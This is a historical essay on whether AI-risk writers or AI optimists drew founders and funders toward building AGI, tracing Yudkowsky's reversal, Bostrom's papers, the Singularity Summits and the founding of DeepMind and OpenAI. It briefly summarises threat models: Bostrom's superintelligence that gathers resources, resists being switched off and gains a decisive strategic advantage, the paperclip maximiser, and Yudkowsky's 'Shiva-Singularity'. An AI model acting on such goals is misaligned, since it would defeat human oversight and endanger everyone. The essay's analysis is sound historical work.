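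In the Plan, Yudkowsky also wanted to give "Internet tycoons and programmers" the full singularitarian message, and science fiction fans and *Wired* readers a version of it. The easiest path would need "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", chief executives attracted by the sparkle, and politicians who stayed out of the way. If Congress passed awkward laws, the project might have to move to Australia or China. He expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source of money in the long run. Singularitarians had already launched a mailing list with a related purpose in March 1999. Its charter, *LIST*, describes pooling members' "time, brains, influence, and money" to reach the singularity.

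This was an open attempt by Yudkowsky, then an optimist, to recruit builders and funders. He wrote that the singularity was such a powerful idea that if his side did not spread it, someone else would. The trystimuli blogger now defends the risk writers with the same argument.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a companion document, gave the reasons for wanting a singularity. It described a "Grand Prize" of endless growth in mind and life for every human being. Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people die every day and wrote that he was working to stop it. He argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible, because sooner or later somebody would build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people could choose only which came first. Delay, he added, would also condemn people then living to die of old age, including his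 four grandparents.

Yudkowsky did consider that the machines might kill everyone. He wrote that even if people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" (after the Hindu god of destruction) might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He had therefore thought of the danger well before it made him cautious, but he lacked a reason to think that it was likely and that it would be a plain loss.

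He took the opposite view on one of the five claims in the prize message. He called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the key technology would go on to control the universe, and he refused to call anyone who wanted a private singularity a singularitarian. His position would not have encouraged a founder who hoped to gain an unbeatable lead.

In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, who paid for its start, and Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins). According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings gave its purpose until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky dropped the open-source scheme almost at once, because he now thought a private research team could do the job with fewer resources. So a charity for building AGI existed ten years before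 DeepMind opened, although that charity, now called MIRI, has become one of the organisations most opposed to building it.

### How and when he changed his mind

The doubt began out of consideration for a donor. Yudkowsky recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that in 2000 he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. By his own argument, their wishes would not count in that case, but they would have a motive to oppose his project. One of them was presumably Atkins, who was paying for it. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should never have cause to regret it, so he began what he considered a small fix, working out what morality to give a machine that did not find one by itself.

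Yudkowsky expanded the repair into a book-length technical study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which he asked whether an AI's actions would be "safe or uncaring" and described how to design a benevolent one. He had given up the belief that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, but his strategy hardly changed. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and he relied on the usual arguments against relinquishment, the policy Bill Joy had proposed the year before.

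In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated the real break to late 2002. Looking back at his 1997 designs, he concluded that they would have killed everybody if anyone had made them work. He credited this conclusion to a better understanding of optimisation, in which a system searches possible outcomes for those that fit its goal. Only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes are good for people, so a designer who does not know how to aim for them will almost certainly miss.

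Yudkowsky also saw that he had been comparing himself with rivals. AGI researchers often told him that if they stopped to work on safety, a less careful project would beat them, and he admitted that he used to say the same. He came to think this reply was mistaken, because the most careful of several teams can still fail and kill everyone. He wrote that only refusing to go ahead until he knew it was safe could have saved him in 2001. That would have meant telling other researchers that he was not ready to write code, and losing a lot of status.

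Yudkowsky seems to have begun to doubt in 2000, conceded the danger in 2001 and given up the rush to build in late 2002 or 2003. The introduction to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final step in 2003. On his website, Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. He wrote the fullest account in 2008 to teach a lesson about admitting mistakes, which may have made the break look cleaner than it was. In the comments, a reader quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organisations pursue the enhancement of human intelligence, and would hand over all his ideas if anyone could find at least a hundred million dollars a year. He was at least open to alternatives to AI by then, though the reader could not tell whether the message came before or after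 the break.

Yudkowsky still wanted to build AGI. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls that his institute hoped to create a Friendly AI itself, and says this was common knowledge among his readers twelve years earlier but the evidence for it is now hard to find. In print, he attacked the excuse that someone careless would otherwise build AGI first, but his institute's ambitions suggested that careful people should build it themselves. A reader could copy the ambition without accepting the argument, which matters for Torres's charge.

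MIRI wrote in 2024 that its goal throughout its history had been to ensure that the long-term future goes well. That is true in the sense that Yudkowsky in 2000 thought a fast singularity was the way to ensure it, but it hides a reversal in what the institute wanted people to do. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* sees more continuity. It reads the old papers as showing that some dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky at every stage, with nanotechnology once in the role that AI has now. It acknowledges that its examples are cherry-picked. But the Plan does express a fear of nanotechnology, which suggests that a taste for urgent, world-saving projects came before the warnings about AI.

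Whether a recruit should be credited to the optimists or the risk writers can depend on when Yudkowsky turned from promise to warning. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* repeats a second-hand claim that a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 introduced Shane Legg of DeepMind to the idea of AGI. Yudkowsky had just published a plan to build AGI within ten years. If Legg did hear such a talk, it would be a mistake to count it as a success for risk writing on the grounds that Yudkowsky later became a risk writer.

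### Bostrom's two arguments

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had no such break. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to make transhumanism respectable in universities. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?", published the same year, he compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century.

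Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks" came out in 2002 in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among these risks, along with nuclear war and the misuse of nanotechnology. The second half of the definition depends on the transhumanist hope that humanity has a glorious potential. Without that potential, there would be little to curtail, and a future in which people go on as they are would not look like a catastrophe.

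Bostrom estimated that potential in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at a time. If each lived a century, every second's delay in settling the supercluster would mean tens of trillions fewer lives. Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than one per cent of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save more lives than avoiding that delay.

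The conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to hurry, since those people are dying. His recent paper recommending a fairly prompt superintelligence, which Haggstrom discusses, counts the deaths of living people in this way.

His other 2003 paper on the subject, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", is harder to classify. It contains the famous example of a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the Earth and then parts of space into factories for them. Bostrom also wrote that such a machine could help with almost any problem, from disease to poverty. He reasoned that someone will probably build a superintelligence sooner or later, so people will have to take the risk anyway. If it comes before nanotechnology, it can help them survive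 nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, they must survive both on their own. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in the Plan, but was backing away from it by the time Bostrom's paper appeared.

Bostrom continued to write about both promise and risk. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where he worked on existential risk, and in 2008 he published "Letter from Utopia", in which a blissful future being urges present-day people to bring it into existence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI.

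The table sorts six of these texts by what each recommended at the time.

| Year | Text | Advice about superhuman AI | Main danger | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky's announcement | Get there as fast as possible | None given | Optimist |
| 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Build it by 2010 | War with nanotechnology, if AI comes too late | Optimist |
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Design it to be benevolent | An uncaring or hostile AI | Mixed |
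| 2002 | Bostrom, "Existential Risks" | Develop protective technologies before dangerous ones | A badly programmed superintelligence, among others | Risk |
| 2003 | Bostrom, "Ethical Issues" | Build it carefully and soon | A machine with the wrong goal | Mixed |
| 2008 | *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* | Do not proceed until it is known to be safe | The death of everyone | Risk |

Both texts that combine promise and warning present the danger as a reason to build AGI well. An ambitious reader of either could come away aware of the danger and wanting to make a career of building AGI.

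### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute and its allies also presented both messages to the same audiences. The first Singularity Summit was held at Stanford University in May 2006. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the series, and the institute ran it. Thiel helped pay for it and was one of the institute's largest donors, so within six years Yudkowsky had found the kind of rich Silicon Valley backer that the Plan called for.

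Kurzweil gave the keynote at Stanford, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom spoke the same day. So did Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who wanted people to refuse such technologies altogether, and Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who doubted much of Kurzweil's forecast. Vinge spoke at the 2008 Summit and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2009. A programmer who came to hear either about living for ever or about the danger of machines killing everyone would have heard about both. A future founder's attendance is therefore weak evidence of which message influenced them, or whether either did.

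Outsiders found the camps hard to tell apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. By then Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years.

The partnership between the optimists and the risk writers ended around the turn of 2013. Kurzweil's Singularity University took over the Summit. The Singularity Institute kept its research and dropped "Singularity" from its name, becoming MIRI.

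### One bundle or two literatures?

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the separation is superficial even now. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and its page on their 2024 paper, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, asks how AGI came to be a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the drive to build it. TESCREAL is an acronym for the seven ideologies they hold responsible:

- transhumanism
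- Extropianism, an early and strongly libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong
- effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources
- longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI, and that these people harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They think warnings about superintelligence and promises of utopia serve the same project, because in both, humanity's future depends on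 AGI. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks.

Their evidence is largely about the movements' origins, members and donors. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others were involved in several of the movements, and the same wealthy donors paid for much of the work. The evidence also includes Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which names "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intellectually gifted people have more children, although he expected genetic engineering to overtake the problem.

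Yudkowsky's early documents support the lineage that critics trace back to eugenics. He wrote in the Principles that singularitarianism took its intellectual heritage from transhumanism and Extropianism, and he treated intelligence as the essence of morality, an idea relevant to the history of eugenics. The Shiva-Singularity goes further than most of what critics allege, since it treats humanity's replacement by something better as acceptable. But he also insisted that whatever the singularity brought must come to all humans alike, which is hard to reconcile with eugenics' division of people into the fit and the unfit.

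The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were already using the acronym in public. They compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and objected that it ignores transhumanism's left-wing and egalitarian strands. The objection has some force against the label as a description of what individuals believe. But as Globaia notes, the paper makes a narrower claim about the ideologies driving the race, and it acknowledges that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to those ideologies. The objection has less force against that claim.

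If an engineer can serve the bundle without having heard of it, then finding engineers who never read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky is no evidence against the theory, and finding some who did is not much evidence for it. The AI Now Institute offers a more commercial explanation. Most developers had moved away from AGI towards methods that worked better, and interest revived in the 2010s when companies such as OpenAI took up the term, first to describe a machine that would surpass human intelligence and later as part of their marketing. Companies could have done this with or without an ideology, but this doesn't explain why OpenAI's founders chose that particular goal.

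The bundle's main weakness in the dispute over recruiting is that shared origins do not show equal effects on readers. Two texts from the same movement, or even the same author, can push people in different directions. In 2000, Yudkowsky asked programmers to help build a superintelligence by the end of the decade, and in 2008 he told them not to start until they knew it was safe. It would be surprising if the later essay recruited as many builders as the earlier plan, and showing that it did would require evidence about readers.

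## DeepMind: how its founders and first investor came to AGI

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Peter Thiel provided most of their initial funding. It is the oldest of the three companies named in Torres's charge, so whatever motivated its founders could also have influenced the other two. Legg changed career after reading a book by Kurzweil. Neither optimists nor risk writers seem to have prompted Hassabis's ambition to build intelligent machines. Thiel worried that such machines would arrive too late.

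### Legg and Kurzweil's timetable

Legg, a New Zealander, was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil's 1999 book of forecasts. He told TIME in 2023 that after reading it he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. He took this forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had defined an ideal intelligent agent mathematically. Legg called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence".

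If Legg's memory is right, Kurzweil helped draw him into the field. Legg was looking back more than twenty years, but he had given the same date in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. He still gave even odds of a "minimal" AGI by 2028 in a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He also had little reason to invent the story. Most AI researchers had dismissed his forecast until shortly before he spoke to TIME, and crediting it to a popular futurist would have done little to impress them.

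The date probably mattered most. Legg would be in his mid-fifties in 2028, so if he believed the forecast, he could expect to see AGI, and perhaps help build it, before he retired.

Legg may also have had influences other than Kurzweil. According to a biography on the events site Upcoming, he had worked for AI companies before he returned to academia, so he may have had the interest already. He had also worked for Ben Goertzel, a researcher who wanted to build human-level AI. Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, and he and Goertzel made it popular. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but Legg arrived at it independently. There is also a second-hand claim that Legg got the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000.

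The order of these influences is hard to establish. It matters less than it might for the dispute with Torres, because Kurzweil, Goertzel and the Yudkowsky of 2000 were all enthusiasts. Whichever of them reached Legg first, he took up AGI after hearing from someone who looked forward to it.

### What Legg did with the warnings

Legg knew the risk writers' case before he helped found DeepMind. The Upcoming biography mentions a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, and in a 2009 blog post he set out his disagreement with the Singularity Institute. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct design had any hope of being safe. Legg thought that backing a single project would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation to fund several promising teams, as a venture capitalist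 would, and drop those that made no progress. The parent organisation would also work on general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

Legg therefore accepted that AGI was dangerous, but not that the danger was a reason to wait. The warnings cannot have drawn him into the field, since he was committed by 2003, when Yudkowsky was only just giving up the rush to build AGI. They may well have affected how he wanted to pursue it. His 2009 plan was a reply to the institute's, and he later led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety.

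At DeepMind, Legg also used warnings in hiring. He told TIME that he would talk to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how they reacted. Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future, but she still went to work there. Warnings could thus help a laboratory identify people who took AGI seriously, though applicants were already interested in DeepMind before they heard them from Legg.

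### The Halloween talk

On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London. According to Lecture List, the UK Transhumanist Association organised the two-hour event. Wood (2009) described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Fifty people came, and Legg showed 43 slides.

About thirty of these slides, which took around 100 minutes with questions, supported the claim that researchers would soon have powerful learning algorithms. One of Legg's examples was MC-AIXI, a program that approximates Hutter's ideal agent. It had learned to play noughts and crosses, find its way through mazes and play a simple version of Pac-Man, though its makers had not given it the best strategy for any game. They were now teaching it draughts. Another twelve slides covered topics including neural networks and the brain's system for learning from reward. Legg had asked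 several researchers whether they would understand that system well by 2020, and they typically said they would well before then.

The last slide described what Legg called the Halloween Scenario. In it, desktop computers perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second by the early 2020s, and many research groups are working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. A program that was almost at human level on a desktop might then suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable consequences. Legg did not expect anyone to have a practical theory of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI by then.

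That slide contains three of the five claims in the prize message: AGI is possible, it is near, and someone will build it anyway. Legg attached a warning to them, but a listener who wanted to build AGI would have learned more from the preceding hour and a half of the talk. Wood acknowledged that it might be unfair to concentrate on its climax.

Wood could think of two responses. Researchers could move from other AGI work to Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard to arrange because people were working independently all over the world. Or people could look for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, which struck him as reckless. Legg responded just over a year later by helping to found a company to build AGI.

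### Whether this was the lecture that led to DeepMind

Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. In a podcast interview with Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), he said that a 2009 lecture by Legg "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Legg explained in the lecture that better algorithms, more data and faster computers were leading to an intelligence explosion. Towards the end he said, smiling, that the result could threaten humanity. When someone in the audience objected that he had offered no remedy, Legg repeated the question, "How do we stop it?", and giggled.

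This was probably the Halloween talk. In both accounts, someone films Legg in 2009 as he argues at length that superhuman AI is coming and turns to the danger near the end. But Mallaby didn't tell Ferriss where the lecture took place, and he gave 2030 as Legg's date for superintelligence, while the slide Wood described was about the early 2020s. Wood also didn't mention Hassabis. Legg could have given a similar lecture elsewhere that year, and he and Hassabis had other opportunities to talk because both were researchers at University College London (UCL), where they met in 2009.

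If it was the same talk, the warning was a small part of it. Mallaby told the story to show how people laugh at dangers too large to take in, so it is weak evidence of what impressed Hassabis. The danger or the technical argument might have moved him. He might also have been glad to find a capable colleague who wanted to build AGI when most scientists thought the idea absurd. The lecture could explain why Hassabis chose Legg as a partner, and perhaps why they started when they did, but Hassabis had been interested in building intelligent machines since long before it.

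### Hassabis before he met Legg

Hassabis took up chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player of his age in the world. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a profile for the magazine 1843, that Hassabis watched his own chess improve and wondered whether a computer could also learn from experience. As a teenager he programmed a hit computer game, *Theme Park*. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* in 2026 that Hassabis's boss at the games studio offered him a cheque worth more than a million dollars in today's money to stay. Hassabis turned it down and went to Cambridge to study computer science.

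In the summer of 1997, soon after an IBM computer beat the world chess champion, Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human player of Go. Charles Matthews, a Go player who mentored him at Cambridge, recalled that at twenty Hassabis was already working out what he needed before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. Matthews believes that Hassabis founded his games company, Elixir, only to gain experience as a manager. After closing Elixir in 2005, Hassabis began a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL.

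This story may be too tidy. Elixir's most ambitious game came out in a pared-down version to lukewarm reviews, and people are tempted to remember a failed company as training for the next one. The Critic notes that Hassabis cooperated at length with Mallaby, who presents AGI as Hassabis's lifelong goal. *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on Mallaby's book, describes AGI as a new ambition that Hassabis had formed by the end of his doctorate.

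Matthews's recollection is useful because he gave it to Hodson, whose interview requests Hassabis had refused. It supports the claim that Hassabis planned to go into AI, but the program he described in 1997 would only have played Go. Hassabis very likely intended to work on AI from the 1990s, but it is less certain that he always had AGI in mind.

Hassabis does credit a book with convincing him that he could build AI. He told Mallaby that he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) in his late teens and took from it that computers would one day be able to do whatever the human brain can do. The book is about how a mind can arise from simple mechanical rules, so it is neither optimist writing nor risk writing. Hofstadter was also one of the doubters at the first Singularity Summit. If Hassabis remembers correctly, his first exposure to the idea of AGI came from someone outside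 both camps.

According to Mallaby, Hassabis was never part of the singularity crowd. He now uses its language, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying we are in "the foothills of the singularity", but this is weak evidence of what he had read in the 1990s.

Hassabis asked Mallaby to read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains to save humanity from aliens, and said that this was how he saw himself. He had read it at about thirty, too late for it to have given him the ambition to save the world. A man who identifies with its hero might take a warning about superintelligence as a reason to take charge. That would support Torres's case, but it is a guess about Hassabis's character, and nothing he is known to have said or written in 2009 confirms it.

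Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist, apparently came for other reasons. *Book Review* describes him as never having believed the talk of superintelligence. He talked to nurses and later led DeepMind's work on hospital software.

### Thiel's fear of delay

Hodson reports that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear for the future was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. By the time he met Hassabis, he had been paying for the Singularity Institute's work for years, so he could easily be mistaken for a follower of the risk writers.

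Thiel made the remark at the institute's own conference before he invested in DeepMind, so he cannot have invented it afterwards to explain the investment. It is an optimist's position, so if the institute had been trying to make its donor afraid of AGI, it had had little success. Thiel may never have donated out of fear of AGI. The institute began as a charity for building AGI, and a donor who wanted the singularity soon could have thought he was paying for it.

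Thiel later told Mallaby that he backed DeepMind because of Hassabis. He thought that people tend to have "one company inside them", and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. Investors like such founders because they don't give up. Thiel also liked ideas that other investors thought foolish, and in 2010 they thought it foolish to try to build AGI.

In Mallaby's account, much of the enthusiasm came from Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek had championed the firm's investment in SpaceX and was looking for another Elon Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and Hassabis's insistence on staying in London put off both him and the other partners. Nosek promised to fly over for board meetings and got the deal through. Nothing in this account suggests that fear of AI moved Nosek or Thiel to invest.

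Hodson says Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Mallaby says Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company, while Business Insider, drawing on the New York Times, gives about $2.25 million. These figures roughly agree, since £1.4 million was worth about $2.2 million at the time.

Jaan Tallinn, who did fear AGI, sometimes appears in lists of DeepMind's seed investors. By his own account, his fund took no part in the first round, so his money did not help start the company. The fund invested in the second and third rounds, which may have helped DeepMind grow, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

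### The 2010 Summit and Yudkowsky's introduction

At the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, Hassabis proposed that AGI researchers copy the brain's general methods of processing information, but not its physical wiring. His talk sounded rather dry among others on replacing the body and defeating ageing. His opening slide carried the DeepMind logo, the first public sign of the company.

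Hodson calls the lecture an alibi. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he needed one minute with Thiel. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he had prepared a remark about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. After hearing it, Thiel agreed to listen to the real pitch the next day.

The accounts differ about where the chess conversation happened. Business Insider puts it at a party at Thiel's home. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby placed it at the conference and said Thiel then invited Hassabis to his house. The accounts also differ about who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. According to *Book Review*, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both of them to Thiel. Hodson's account doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

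These accounts are consistent if Legg knew the organisers, Yudkowsky made the introduction and Hassabis then used his line about chess. Yudkowsky was well placed to make the introduction, since Thiel funded his institute. But *Book Review* summarises Mallaby's book, so the two are not independent sources. The introduction probably happened, though it is less certain than the investment.

The dates also may not quite fit Mallaby's claim that the lecture led to DeepMind. If Hassabis spent a year on his approach to Thiel, he began in about August 2009, more than two months before the Halloween talk. He was then looking for money before he heard the lecture, unless Mallaby's claim refers to an earlier one. Hassabis may have been rounding up, since the Summit came nearly ten months after Halloween.

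If Yudkowsky did introduce Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, Torres can fairly say that the best-known risk writer helped DeepMind get its first money. Yudkowsky did so even though he had been telling AGI researchers in print since 2008 not to proceed until they knew it was safe. But his warnings did not draw Thiel, Hassabis or Legg to AGI, because all three already wanted it. An acquaintance from the chess world who had never heard of AI risk could have made the same introduction.

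Risk writing may still have helped indirectly, because Yudkowsky's institute was gathering people who took AGI seriously when few scientists did. But the Summit was also Kurzweil's and Thiel's project, so the meeting cannot be credited to risk writing alone.

### What DeepMind needed in order to open in 2010

Hassabis officially founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. The table lists what the company needed by then and the people and writing that supplied it. The last column is a judgement about whether DeepMind could have met each need elsewhere in time.

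| What DeepMind needed | Who supplied it | Where their interest came from | Could it have come from elsewhere by 2010? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A founder to lead the company and sell the idea | Hassabis | Chess, games and Hofstadter's book | Almost certainly not |
| A scientific partner committed to AGI | Legg | Kurzweil, and perhaps Goertzel or the early Yudkowsky | Probably not |
| Most of the first £2 million | Thiel and Nosek | A wish for faster progress, and faith in Hassabis | Possibly, but probably later |
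| A way to meet Thiel | The Summit, Legg and apparently Yudkowsky | Optimists and risk writers together | Quite likely |

DeepMind depended most on Hassabis's route to AGI. Thiel backed the company because of Hassabis, who had already founded one company and learned from its failure. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if that had been possible, which suggests he would have kept trying without Legg or Founders Fund.

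Legg's route was probably necessary too, at least for a company with this aim in that year. He brought a worked-out case that AGI was coming, and he connected Hassabis with the people around the Summit. Without him, Hassabis might have spent longer in neuroscience or started with a narrower goal. If so, optimist writing helped bring DeepMind about, because Kurzweil's book had helped send Legg back to university. But Legg had worked as an engineer for AI companies, and for Goertzel in particular, so he might have ended up in the same place without the book.

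It is harder to judge whether DeepMind could have raised the money without Thiel. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest. But Ferriss read out a passage from Mallaby's own book that describes David Gammon, an eccentric financier whom Hassabis had nearly won over. Gammon saw a "deeply religious aspect" in AGI and described the work as finding God's algorithm. So at least one other person with money was tempted, for reasons that had little to do with Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. Two million pounds is also not a huge sum, and DeepMind began in an attic in Bloomsbury. Without Thiel, a smaller company founded a year or two later seems more likely than no company at all.

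Torres's best remaining argument is that Legg's warning may have convinced Hassabis, in the months after they met, that a plan he had put off for years could not wait. Risk writing would then have affected when DeepMind opened, even though it had not given either man the wish to build AGI. The biographer Mallaby says that every early AI laboratory began with people saying they must not destroy humanity, so DeepMind's founders were thinking about the danger from the start. But his remark, made seventeen years later, and a lecture that was mostly about feasibility are not enough to show that the warning affected the timing. An email or diary from those months in which Hassabis gave the danger as his reason for starting would be strong evidence.

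## OpenAI: a laboratory founded on stated fear

OpenAI's founders left the kind of evidence that is missing for DeepMind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI opened less than seven months later. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

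This document is the best single piece of evidence for Torres's charge, because it shows a founder starting from the danger of AI and arriving at a plan to build it. But it mixes three motives that a person can have separately: fear of AGI, fear that only Google would have it, and a desire to build it. Someone who feared AGI but trusted Google might have left the work to Google, and a person can want to build AGI without having either fear.

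### Musk's first alarm

Musk seems to have learned to fear AI from Demis Hassabis, before he read any of the books he later recommended. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, the two met in about 2012 at a conference run by Peter Thiel's investment fund. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

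Musk therefore invested in an AGI company because of a warning, two years before Bostrom's book came out. But the warning came in conversation from Hassabis, a founder who had made a point of meeting him. Hassabis may have learned the argument from Shane Legg or Yudkowsky, both of whom he knew, in which case the risk writers deserve some of the credit or blame. The Times account doesn't trace the argument back that far.

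Musk also worried early about who would control AI. When Google was trying to buy DeepMind, he urged Hassabis not to sell. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Fortune (2023) takes the remark from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Hassabis sold anyway, for $500 million according to Fortune and $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. If Isaacson's account is right, Musk had both fears before *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014.

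### What Bostrom's book added

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. If the machine's abilities grew quickly enough, the first project to build one could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom presented this as a danger. He warned that competing teams would neglect safety to finish first, and he wanted them to collaborate and to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

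Bostrom spent a whole chapter on the idea that the first builder would gain the most, which Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had barely suggested. He also reported surveys in which the typical AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, and he thought a good outcome would be worth an astronomical amount. His book contains all five claims in the prize message, although he hedged about the dates, so the most famous warning about AI gave ambitious readers a more complete case for building it than the optimists' own books did.

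Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) reported his warning that people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, Musk said governments should start to regulate AI, and that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Musk had therefore publicly endorsed two works of risk writing more than a year before OpenAI opened. In these 2014 remarks he asked for caution and regulation but did not propose a laboratory.

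### Altman before and after

Altman's case is easier to judge, because he wrote about AI both before and after Bostrom's book. His February 2014 blog post *AI* told readers that AI was probably the technology trend they were wrongly ignoring. He thought AGI probably wouldn't work, but that if it did, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". He liked an idea from the AI researcher Andrew Ng that a single algorithm might explain all learning in the brain. His main doubt was whether a program could ever be creative or decide for itself what it wanted. He mentioned no catastrophe, and the best outcome he could think of was that computers would get very good at doing things and people very good at thinking.

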